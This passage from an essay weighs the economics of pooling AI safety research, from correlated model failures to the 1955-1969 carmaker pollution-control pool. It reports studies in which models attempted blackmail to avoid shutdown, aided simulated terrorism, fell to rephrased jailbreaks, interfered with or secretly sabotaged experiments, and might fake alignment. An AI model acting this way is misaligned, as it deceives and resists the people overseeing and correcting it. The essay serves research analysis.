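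A merged owner may also prefer to fund only one team, the objection Denicolò and Polo raised in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation* (2018). In the example above, it would do so if the cost fell from 75e² to 40e². The owner would then fund one team enough to make success certain, whereas two rivals facing the same costs would have a 0.92 chance of at least one success. Denicolò and Polo conclude that mergers tend to hold back small innovations and encourage large ones.

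No real safety programme can buy certainty, and relying on one team is risky if nobody knows which approach will work.

### Weakest-link and best-shot safety

In the example, the probability that somebody finds the safeguard and the probability that both labs have it matter to different degrees for different dangers. Two rules from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) help describe this difference. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everybody's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as when each farmer on a low island maintains a stretch of the sea wall and the flood comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution, as when several people shoot at an incoming missile and one hit is enough.

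Refusing to help terrorists is close to weakest-link safety, since a terrorist can use whichever model is easiest to trick. The pool in the first version of the example is much better than rivalry here, because the chance that both labs are protected is 0.57 with the pool and 0.23 with rivalry. A tool that finds and repairs flaws in widely used software is closer to best-shot safety, since whichever lab builds it, the tool protects everyone from hackers, even those using a competitor's model. Rivalry is better in this case, with a 0.73 chance that at least one lab succeeds, compared with 0.57 for the pool.

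Other harms grow with the number of people exposed, and the ordinary sum is a better measure for these. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, protecting one of two equally popular models prevents half the harm. Rivals in the first version protect 0.95 labs on average, the joint-budget pool protects 1.15, and sharing with separate budgets protects 0.75. For this kind of harm, a pool with separate budgets is therefore worse than no pool.

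When each lab earns only 5 from a shared safeguard, rivalry wins under all three rules.

In a pool that shares everything, finding a safeguard is a best-shot problem, because one success is enough for all the members, but putting it into every product may be a weakest-link problem. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested how people behave under each rule. Free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. Someone who neglects their part of a sea wall floods their own house along with the rest of the island, but someone who expects a neighbour to shoot down an incoming missile can save their ammunition. Getting members to do the research should therefore be harder than getting them to use it, which is another reason to share the cost.

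But members will use the research willingly only if being the weak link hurts them more than it helps them. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, part of a series of blog posts on modelling AI governance, gives an example where the opposite is true. Two labs earn 1 each if both act safely. A risky action triples a lab's payoff but has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. If one lab takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and its careful rival 0.5. If both do, each can expect 0.75. Each lab does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, so both take it, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful.

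Sharing research would not solve these labs' problem, because they already know how to be safe. They would need an enforceable promise to act safely. In a more detailed version of the same model, labs buy more safety when it gets cheaper, but they also spend some of the savings on performance. A pool that makes safety research more efficient could likewise free some money for competing on performance.

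Uncertainty about costs also causes problems. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* examines weakest-link problems in which each participant knows only its own costs. Several outcomes are possible because each participant's contribution depends on what it expects from the others, and even the best outcome is inefficient. An AI developer that expects a competitor to be careless has little reason to pay for expensive protection against a shared threat. It may be more willing to pay if it can see the competitor's safety work.

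### Unequal labs, outsiders, liability and conscience

The two labs in the example are identical, face no outside competitors or lawsuits, and care only about money. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result.

**Unequal labs.** *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extends the 1988 model to firms of different sizes. Suppose that in the example the second lab's research costs four times as much, 300e², and each lab again earns 40 when both have the safeguard. As rivals, the stronger lab succeeds with probability 0.63 and the weaker with probability 0.10, so both are protected only 7% of the time. A joint-budget pool raises this to 53%. But if each lab pays for its own team, the stronger lab's expected profit falls from about 29 to about 3, while the weaker lab's rises from about 3 to about 20. The leading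 lab therefore has the most reason to refuse the pool when it would do the most good. The weaker lab could offer to pay part of the leader's costs, but the two labs earn less in total than they did as rivals, so no such payment would leave both better off.

**Outside rivals.** A capable lab outside the pool can restore the members' incentive to work on safety. If it already has a safeguard that the members lack, they will lose customers to it, so each member gains from catching up even if they all do so together. Splitting a large pool can have a similar effect. Kamien and Zang show that two competing research groups sometimes lead to lower prices than one industry-wide group, and that in those cases two is the best number. For weakest-link dangers, however, an outsider can make the pool nearly useless, because a terrorist will use the outsider's model if it is equally capable and has no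 safeguard.

**Liability.** If a lab without the safeguard can expect to pay 30 in damages whatever its rival does, having the safeguard is worth 30 more in every case. In the version where each lab earned only 5 from a shared safeguard, liability raises the probability that both labs are protected from 0.17 to 0.28 when they compete, and from 0.12 to 0.54 when they pool their budgets. The pool therefore protects both labs more often than competition does, instead of less often. Competition is still more likely to produce the discovery, since at least one rival succeeds with probability 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the pool.

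Courts provide this incentive only for harm that victims can trace to a particular company. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that liability, regulation and customer demand may all be weaker for AI than for other products. For example, it is uncertain who should pay when an autonomous system injures a bystander. Pooling is therefore least reliable where the law is weakest, unless the developers have another reason to want safety.

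**Concern for safety itself.** They may have such a reason, because the people who run and work for AI companies often care whether their products hurt anyone. Suppose each lab in the first version of the example values every protected lab at 20, including its rival. The joint-budget pool now protects both labs with probability 0.77, compared with 0.33 if they stay rivals. Counting both money and the value it places on protection, each lab values pooling at about 41 and staying rivals at about 36, so both would join. Neither would give away its discoveries without an agreement, because it would lose 60 in profit for a benefit it values at 20.

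Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit. They don't find this plausible but use it to study a pessimistic case, and they caution that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Concern for safety helps a pool only if it is strong enough to affect members' budgets after they sign the agreement. If a company joins because its researchers want to prevent accidents, but its finance department then cuts the safety team because other members' results arrive free, it will behave much like the lab that chose 0.21.

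## Duplicated research and independent approaches

In the example of two labs looking for the same safeguard, each lab's chance of success was independent of the other's. Real labs often try the same idea, and then they tend to succeed or fail together. This matters for the third premise of the argument for harm, that too few independent research efforts remain outside the pool. Four outside laboratories that all rely on one method may still put commercial pressure on the pool's members, but they offer little protection if that method fails.

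### When a second team is worth paying for

Exact duplication happens when two labs run the same experiment in the same way and the second learns only what the first already knew. It is hard to avoid while companies don't share their failures. For example, OpenAI could waste two months discovering that a certain filter doesn't stop jailbreaks because Google had already spent two months finding this out and hadn't shared the result.

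The purpose of replication is to check a result, though in a budget it can look identical to duplicated research. A technique that makes one company's model more honest may do nothing for another's, and faulty grading software can make a useless technique look good, so somebody has to repeat the important experiments.

Parallel approaches are different methods aimed at the same problem. To stop a model from helping with biological weapons, one lab might remove dangerous papers from the training data while another trains the model to refuse. Each method can catch cases that the other misses, so having a second method can add protection. How much it adds depends on whether the two methods fail in the same cases.

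Suppose a safety test misses 10% of the dangerous flaws in a model, and a second test also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If their errors are fully correlated, they miss the same flaws, so together they still miss 10%. For a correlation of ρ between these extremes, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of one half gives 5.5%.

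A less accurate test can be the better one to add if it misses different flaws. If the first test misses 10% of flaws, adding a second that independently misses 30% reduces the share missed by both to 3%, while adding one that misses the same 10% leaves the share at 10%. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to research priorities and argue that funders should often prefer a method that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails like all the others. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures are perfectly correlated.

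The 1% figure applies only if somebody runs both tests on the same model. If each lab runs only its own test on its own model, each still misses 10% of its own flaws. Suppose both models have a flaw that a terrorist could exploit in either. The chance that at least one lab misses it is 19% if their tests are independent and 10% if they use the same test. When one vulnerable model is enough to cause harm, different methods that the labs keep to themselves are therefore worse than a single common method, and the best arrangement is for labs to develop different methods and then share them.

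### Evidence from software

Engineers have tested this kind of protection with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of a missile-defence program without talking to each other. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

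In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases and found 429 cases in which at least two failed together, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Voting still reduced failures a lot, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But if the failures had been independent, groups of three would have averaged fewer than one, so shared errors account for nearly all of the remaining failures.

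*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Combining five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure was below 30% when the programs came from a single model. If two tests that each miss 10% of safety problems achieved the same 44%, together they would miss about 6%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent.

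Many of the shared errors that Ron and colleagues found came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Separate safety teams could likewise make the same errors as each other if they all work from one vague definition of dangerous behaviour.

### Why competitors may choose the same method

In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson explained why it can be worthwhile to fund several teams working on one problem. Early guesses about which design will succeed are unreliable, and early work is cheap compared with finishing the product, so it makes sense to start several designs, see how they go, and drop the weaker ones before the expensive stage.

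That reasoning applies to a single buyer who chooses all the projects. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin showed in 1987 that competing firms, which each choose their own, may choose projects that are too similar. In a hypothetical example, two labs want a safeguard that is worth 100 in profit to a lab that finds it alone, or 50 to each if both find it. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance, independently of A. Labs that use the same method succeed or fail together.

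If both labs use A, each can expect 30. A lab that switched to B could expect only 21, so neither switches, and the chance that anybody finds the safeguard is 60%. It would be 72% if one lab used A and the other used B. Suppose instead that the labs form a pool with a joint budget and that each project costs 10. A second team on A adds nothing, while a team on B adds 12 to the members' combined expected payoff, so the pool funds one team on each and removes the duplication that competition caused.

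With other numbers, pooling lowers the chance of success. If A has a 50% chance, B has a 40% chance, and each project costs 25, a lab whose rival is on A can expect 30 before costs from choosing B and 25 from also choosing A. The rivals therefore choose different methods, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. A pool would fund only A, because adding B would raise the members' combined expected profit before costs by 20, which is less than B costs. The chance of success would then fall to 50%. A competing lab is willing to pay for B because 10 of its expected 30 comes out of the other lab's profit.

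In Igor Letina's 2016 model of how firms choose among research projects, mergers similarly reduce both duplicated research and the variety of approaches. A competition authority assessing claimed savings from avoided duplication should therefore ask which projects the members plan to close and whether anyone else is trying the same methods.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

OpenAI and Anthropic showed what a second set of tests can add when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models in June and July 2025. They published the results on 27 August. In a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic argued that no single team can explore all the useful ideas for such tests.

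OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. The Claude models were very good at following a business customer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. They were somewhat worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, and often failed when a harmful question was rephrased to ask how people did something in the past. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. In tests for scheming, meaning deceptively pursuing hidden aims, Sonnet 4 and o3 did best.

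Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, it looked mainly at help with misuse, flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and sabotage. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or plan terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. All the models, including Anthropic's own, sometimes attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Overall, o3 seemed better aligned than Claude Opus 4.

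Neither company clearly discovered something the other had missed. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on, though it singled out some of the scenarios as new, including whistleblowing, "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior". OpenAI urged Anthropic to pay attention to the refusals on factual questions, but OpenAI's tests don't establish whether Anthropic already knew about them. The exercise was perhaps more useful as replication. o3 was fairly robust in both companies' tests, which is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone.

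Neither set of tests was entirely independent of the company that wrote it. OpenAI developed some of its hostile conversations by attacking its own models and then replayed them against Claude, so it may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. When OpenAI read the answers, it found that errors by its automatic grader explained most of an apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and its test software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

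The largest limitation was that both companies tested models already on sale, so customers were exposed to any flaw before the rival could find it. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. The arrangement was also fragile. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access soon after the tests in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

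### How alike the models are

Claude is a useful judge of GPT-4o only if it detects mistakes that GPT-4o makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected from random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate weaker models because it marked the errors they shared as correct.

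In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Averaging three equally good forecasters with errors that similar is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, since an unforeseeable event counts as an error for all three. But human forecasters face unforeseeable events too, and Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between their errors.

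All three models are now old. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested a newer group of 38 and again found that models from different companies often fail together. Tieman and Markou measured how differently two models write by checking how much a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers didn't predict correlated failure. An authority could use such a measure to check whether five developers amount to five independent sources, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

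Tests of how models behave are more direct evidence about safety than exam questions and forecasts. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran the same staged situations on models from six developers. In one, an AI agent working for a laboratory objects to an experiment its managers have decided to run. All twelve models sometimes interfered openly without permission. Secret sabotage was almost entirely limited to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did it in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other models never did it in a combined 200 runs. The comparison is rough because the researchers developed the scenario partly on Gemini, but it suggests that some failures are common across the industry and others are specific to one company.

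A rival's tests are most useful for finding problems peculiar to one model, because a company can easily miss its own model's peculiarities. Companies can do this kind of cross-testing without pooling their research. Researchers, some of them at Anthropic, could test Gemini because Google had already released it.

### How alike the safety methods are

Dung and Mai looked at seven methods for aligning models and judged, by reasoning rather than experiment, which of seven general problems could defeat each one. In their judgment, the three methods that are cheap and easy to add to current models have nearly the same weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another replaces the people with an AI that follows written principles, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned to fake good behaviour early in training,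 or if judging an answer were about as hard as producing it. Growth in models' abilities could also defeat all three. The first could fail because people cannot reliably rate work far beyond their own skill, and the other two could fail if one generation of models were suddenly much more capable than the last.

The methods with the fewest weaknesses are expensive. "Scientist AI" would be a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Iterated amplification would have people break hard tasks into pieces that weaker AI systems can do, then train a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai doubt that private laboratories will pay for either, because they would fall behind. If so, competition has already reduced the range of safety methods that companies pursue, since they all have the same reason to avoid these two.

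Other evidence seems to show variety. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models on nine serious risks, and no model came first on more than two. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that most leading models behaved well in ordinary use but differed sharply when testers tried to jailbreak them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe.

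These are differences in results, though, and companies can get different results from the same method by applying it with more or less care. Greater care does not protect a company from a flaw in the method itself. There is fairly good evidence that developers differ in how safe their models are today, but much weaker evidence that they would fail independently if a common method stopped working.

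The companies became similar without any agreement to pool research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method based on people's ratings in 2017, and Anthropic published its version with AI feedback in 2022, so anybody could copy them. Staff also take methods with them when they change companies. Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, as Felstead recounts, and went on to lead similar work at Anthropic. Public benchmarks give every company the same targets, which may be why models look so similar on ordinary safety questions and so different under attack. Spiro adds overlapping training data and similar designs as possible causes. Nobody has separated the effects of these influences, so it is hard to say how much more alike a formal pool would make the companies.

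This evidence has mixed implications for the third premise. If developers already rely on much the same methods, pooling destroys less independence. But in that case, simply counting the developers outside the pool overstates the protection they provide, and if the pool absorbs the one laboratory doing something different, more independence is lost than the count would show.

### What pooling could save

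The case for pooling is strongest where labs repeat each other's work. Suppose three companies each assign 20 specialists to build a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Few people know both virology and AI. One shared team of 20 could build the test, ten people could check it independently, and the other 30 could work on dangers that nobody is studying. Fewer people would also have to handle hazardous information.

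Experiments on the largest models are expensive. To find out whether a change in training makes a model more honest, a company may have to train it twice, with and without the change, and run thousands of trials on each version. If the method fails, rivals who never hear about it can spend the same money to get the same answer. Sharing failures would prevent this without requiring any company to share a successful safeguard, although companies would need to describe each experiment well enough for others to judge whether the method itself was flawed or just poorly carried out.

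Small developers gain the most from pooling. They may never be able to afford their own specialists in biological weapons or the computing power for intensive tests, so without shared research they would often have none, and in those cases pooling replaces no independent approach. Felstead argues that sharing methods would raise the minimum level of safety across the industry, and that sharing incidents would stop companies from repeating one another's mistakes. For weakest-link dangers, everyone benefits when a small company gets a safeguard it could not have developed. That benefit could outweigh a good deal of lost effort among the pool's largest members.

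### What a pool could drop

A pool that saves money by closing duplicate projects has to decide which projects are duplicates. Two teams working on deception can seem to be duplicating each other even if one studies a model's answers and the other its internal workings. Dung and Mai found that a combination of this general kind covers far more potential failures than either approach alone. They favour combining debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. On their analysis, the two together cover almost every failure they considered, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

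A committee that ranks proposals by how well each works alone could easily reject one of that pair. It would choose a test that misses 10% of flaws over one that misses 30%, even if the pool already has a test that misses the same 10%. Companies deciding separately can make this mistake too, but they are less likely to all make it about the same project. The members' products could all have the same safety weakness, even if they kept differing in price, speed and style, as Felstead expects.

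On the other hand, a pool might fund the expensive approaches that competition discourages. Members would lose little business by doing the research alone, but a company that adopted a safer, less capable kind of AI as a result would lose customers unless its rivals adopted it too. The members would therefore have to agree on what to sell as well as what to study, and such an agreement is much harder to defend under antitrust law.

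Some approaches are worth keeping even if they have no use yet. Dung and Mai suggest holding methods in reserve in case, for example, models begin to resist shutdown and the usual training cannot stop them. A shared budget is a good way to pay for such a reserve, provided its managers don't have to justify every project by its benefit to the members' current models.

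## The smog case: carmakers that shared pollution-control research

The big American carmakers pooled their research on pollution control from 1955 until 1969, when the Justice Department made them stop. This is the closest American case to pooled safety research on AI. Smog resembles the AI dangers that customers will not pay to prevent, because a driver who buys a cleaner car breathes the same air as everyone else. But the companies settled before trial, so the court documents are a much better record of what the government suspected and prohibited than of what the companies did.

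### The 1955 agreement

By the early 1950s scientists had found that cars caused much of the smog over Los Angeles, and the public wanted the carmakers to do something about it. On 1 July 1955 the companies signed a cross-licensing agreement, and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, administered it. Each company let the others use its patents on pollution-control devices without royalties, and all promised to exchange "all technical data and other information" about the devices through one of the association's subcommittees.

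In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), Judge Manuel Real, who handled the later private lawsuits, wrote that the arrangement also barred each company from publishing its development data or offering a new device to the public unless all the others agreed. A company that only has to share an invention can still be the first to sell it, but this condition let rivals block the launch.

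*Modified Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1982), a later order in the government's case, lists the reports the companies exchanged in the last two years. Sixty-seven came from a panel on measuring exhaust emissions, and most of those concern instruments and test procedures. Another eighty came from a panel on engines and vehicles and relate more to products. On 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors all gave that panel reports on their emission controls for 1970 models, so each company could compare its plans with the others' months before the cars went on sale.

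### What the government alleged

The Justice Department sued those four companies and their association on 10 January 1969. Its complaint, quoted in the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), alleged that since 1953 they had agreed to "eliminate all competition among themselves" when researching, developing, making and installing pollution-control equipment.

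The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981), an appeals court ruling in the same case, summarises the charges. The companies had allegedly agreed to do all their research on a non-competitive basis, to limit publicity about it, and to install new equipment only on a common date, which they agreed three times to postpone. They had also allegedly agreed to assess outsiders' patents jointly, and to insist that if one of them obtained a licence from an outsider, the rest could have the same terms. Inventors who would normally hope to have Ford and General Motors compete for a device in effect faced a single buyer under this arrangement.

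The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which fifteen states filed on much the same allegations, describes two of the postponements. The first involved positive crankcase ventilation, which sends unburned gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine. According to the states, the companies agreed in 1961 not to install it outside California until the 1963 model year, although they could have done so a year earlier and some had been willing to. In late 1962 and 1963, they allegedly agreed to delay an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require.

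*Time* reported in January 1969 that General Motors had developed the device and that it added only $5 to $10 to the price of a car, so lack of knowledge or money would not explain the first delay. A year's delay would have put several million more cars on the road without the device.

The carmakers denied any wrongdoing, and the federal government had indeed encouraged them to work together. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the kind of joint work the government said it wanted.

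### Outside inventors in California

The remaining dispute over timing was about exhaust controls. According to *Time*, the government alleged that car executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to put these controls on all 1966 models. The government said the companies then installed them only because firms outside the car industry had developed similar devices. *Time* names two firms that had developed exhaust controls, the chemical company W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry.

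The carmakers gave their side in General Motors' *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a collection of official papers the defendants filed together. According to its index, California approved three exhaust devices for factory installation on new 1966 models, as well as systems from Chrysler, General Motors, Ford and American Motors. The state also commended the four companies for their contribution to its programme.

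If the government's account is right, this episode supports the third premise of the argument for harm, because competition from outside the pool made its members move faster. It also suggests that the carmakers either already had the technology or could develop it quickly once they had a reason to.

The outside companies gained little. The Detroit carmakers rejected the devices from Grace and American Machine & Foundry and used their own, and the appendix records the later "effective decertification" of exhaust controls that vehicle manufacturers had not developed. An inventor who saw this would have had little reason to try again. Outside rivals can therefore put pressure on a pool once and then disappear, particularly when the pool's members are also their only large customers.

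### The 1969 decree

On 29 October 1969 the court entered a consent decree, a settlement that both sides accept and a judge can enforce. It states that the companies admitted nothing and that the judge made no findings. According to the State of Washington, Attorney General John Mitchell said that continuing the suit might take ten years and would delay efforts to get the companies to act. A lawyer for General Motors said the carmakers had settled to free their experts from litigation and "get on with the job". In *Smelly Business*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complains that the companies paid no fine and says that the government had considered criminal charges before choosing a civil suit.

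The decree prohibited the companies from conspiring to limit the development or sale of pollution controls. It specifically banned agreements to delay installation, restrict publicity or jointly value outsiders' patents. The companies had to leave the 1955 agreement within 120 days and could not sign another covering future patents. They also had to license the existing patents royalty-free to anyone who asked. The settlement therefore made existing inventions more widely available than the pool had, while letting each company profit from its own future inventions.

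The most detailed provision banned the exchange of "restricted information". This meant unpublished, confidential information about applied research, or about developing, making, selling or installing pollution controls. It included a company's unpublished policies as well as its technical secrets. The companies could still share three kinds of information:

- **Basic research** into what cars emit, what causes the emissions, what harm they do, and theories of how to control them.
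- **Testing and measurement**, meaning the equipment and methods for finding out how well a device works.
- **Test results on advanced prototypes**, meaning production prototypes at a late stage, if the companies exchanged the information solely for testing or measurement.

For example, Ford could tell General Motors which exhaust gases produced the most smog and how to measure them, but not how its own unfinished device removed them. This distinction makes economic sense. Basic findings usually leak to rivals anyway, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin noted, so a company loses little of its lead by sharing them. Using the same method to measure emissions also makes it easier to tell which company's device is better. By the time a prototype is nearly ready for production, its maker has done most of the inventive work and has a head start in selling it.

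The line between basic and applied research is harder to draw than the decree implies. The decree classified "theories of control" as basic research without specifying when work on a theory became applied research. An engineer with a promising theory of how to reduce nitrogen oxides may already be partway to designing a device.

The consent decree allowed several exceptions. A company could sell or license specific confidential information it already had, so a carmaker that had fallen behind could buy help from one that was ahead. Because the seller would be paid, unlike under the 1955 agreement, it would still have a reason to do the research. The companies could also make otherwise lawful agreements with outside firms that produced no more than 2% of the world's vehicles, and the Justice Department could approve other exchanges in writing. Anyone could use what a company published, including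 papers it presented at engineering meetings open to people from outside the industry.

A separate provision barred the companies from making most joint statements to regulators about emission or safety standards. In particular, they needed the regulator's authorisation to say jointly whether they could meet a standard by a certain date. Regulators relied on the industry's own estimates of what was possible, and a company that had to answer separately might admit that it could do better than the rest.

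The bans on exchanging restricted information and making joint statements would expire after ten years unless the court extended them. The other bans had no time limit.

### What the private lawsuits established

Many states and cities thought the decree did too little, because millions of cars without good pollution controls were still on the road, so they filed their own suits against the carmakers. In 1973 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the states could not claim damages on behalf of their citizens but could ask for other remedies. The plaintiffs mainly wanted the carmakers to pay to install controls on cars already sold.

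At this stage the plaintiffs conceded, as the district court recorded, that they would not try to prove that the carmakers had delayed the development of any specific device or conspired to keep other manufacturers from making and selling devices. They still alleged that the carmakers had agreed to delay installing devices they already had or could readily produce. The alleged delays were longer than the single year in the original complaint. For instance, the plaintiffs claimed that the companies could have installed crankcase ventilation nationally from the 1960 model year instead of 1963.

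Real assumed, only for the sake of argument, that there had been some agreement to delay installation, and ruled that proving it would not get the plaintiffs what they wanted. He reasoned that antitrust law exists to protect competition and that the smog came from "the free marketing of a smog producing product". He dismissed their claims in November 1973.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The plaintiffs had admitted that the alleged conduct ended in 1969 and that the carmakers were now "competing like crazy" on pollution control. The judges held that making the companies refit old cars would clean the air but would not stop a continuing violation or restore competition. No court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law.

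When the plaintiffs made the concession about development, they did not say that the pool had left research unharmed. They wanted existing devices put on old cars, so they only needed to show that the devices had existed, which is much easier than showing when somebody would have invented a better one. Still, they made the concession after both sides had largely finished collecting evidence, and they would probably have wanted to use any documents they had found showing that the carmakers had held back research.

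### How the ban on sharing ended

In October 1978 the Justice Department asked the court to extend the two temporary bans for another ten years. It argued, in the Ninth Circuit's summary, that most buyers would not pay more for a cleaner car, but that carmakers could still compete through regulation. A company that made a breakthrough could persuade regulators to set a standard that only it could meet, and its rivals would then have to pay for a licence. But if the companies exchanged confidential research, each could slow its own work to the pace of the industry "laggard".

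Suppose that General Motors had invented a better device, regulators had required new cars to match its performance, and rivals that built four million cars a year had paid $2 a car to use it. General Motors would have received $8 million a year on these hypothetical figures, but nothing under the 1955 agreement. The argument matters for the first premise because it explains how firms might compete to reduce harm to third parties even when customers don't care about it. However, it depends on regulators tightening the rules when one company shows that it can do better.

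Judge Jesse Curtis first granted the extension, then changed his mind in July 1979 after Ford asked him to reconsider. He thought the country now cared at least as much about saving fuel as about smog, and that solving both problems would take cooperation. The government had itself approved a deal in which General Motors would give Chrysler two prototype emission-control systems and help from its engineers, and a similar deal with American Motors. Ford complained that these deals put it at a disadvantage, which suggests the shared technology was worth having.

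In April 1981 the appeals court told Curtis to reconsider. It said he should have begun with what the two sides meant when they agreed that the bans could be extended, instead of relying on his own view of the public interest. The judges expressed "neither approval nor disapproval" of the government's theory about sharing.

By then Ronald Reagan was president and the Justice Department had lost interest in the extension. On 3 August 1981 it agreed with the carmakers to let the two bans lapse, and Curtis approved. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the Department had ignored a law requiring it to explain changes to antitrust settlements publicly and invite comments. Curtis let the group join the case and on 17 November cancelled his approval, in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Central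 District of California, 1981). His order was about procedure and did not address whether sharing research was harmful.

The two sides returned with a new settlement, which the court entered on 19 November 1982. It expired five years later.

| Agreements between carmakers | 1969 decree | 1982 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the installation of devices | Banned, with no time limit | Banned for five years |
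| Exchanging confidential applied research | Banned for ten years, with exceptions | Allowed as part of otherwise lawful joint research |
| Making joint statements to regulators about standards | Banned for ten years, with exceptions | Allowed |
| Sharing future patents, restricting publicity or valuing outsiders' patents jointly | Banned, with no time limit | No specific ban, but companies had to send the Justice Department a copy of the agreement |

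### Whether the sharing or the agreed dates did the harm

One reading of the case is that sharing research was itself harmful. If General Motors had to give every discovery to Ford, it had less reason to look for one, and reports like those of December 1968 would have reassured each company that nobody was about to get ahead. Real, who had no doubt seen more of the evidence than most people, called the pool's results "less than spectacular", which is consistent with this reading.

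The plaintiffs' remark about "competing like crazy" is weak evidence for the same reading, because it describes the years after the sharing stopped, and the law changed at almost the same time. General Motors' *Supplemental Memorandum in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1971) relies heavily on the Clean Air Amendments of December 1970, which required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than the 1970 limits allowed. General Motors reprinted a July 1971 passage in which the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the carmakers' research had increased significantly since the amendments passed. A company facing that deadline would have worked harder with or without the decree.

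Members of the pool also appear to have kept thinking for themselves. Chrysler insisted on reducing pollution by modifying the engine while others favoured adding devices, and Real remarked that this made "cooperative" something of a euphemism. The free licences also let every carmaker use the crankcase device that General Motors had developed, as supporters of pooling would hope.

On the other reading, the companies did the harm by agreeing on when to install devices they had already invented. Installing a device early would have won a carmaker few customers and shown regulators that the others could do the same, so all of them had a reason to want everyone to wait. An agreement to wait could delay cleaner cars even if the research had gone as fast as possible.

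The second reading has better support. The allegations about delayed installation specify a device, a year and companies that were willing to install it, while those about lost research are general. After years of collecting evidence, the private plaintiffs chose to rely on the claim of delayed installation. In 1982 the Justice Department dropped the ban on exchanging research but kept the ban on agreed delays, although this may reflect the new administration's views more than anything it had learned about the carmakers. None of this is proof, nor does it show that sharing research was harmless, because research that nobody did leaves less evidence than a device that sat unused for a year.

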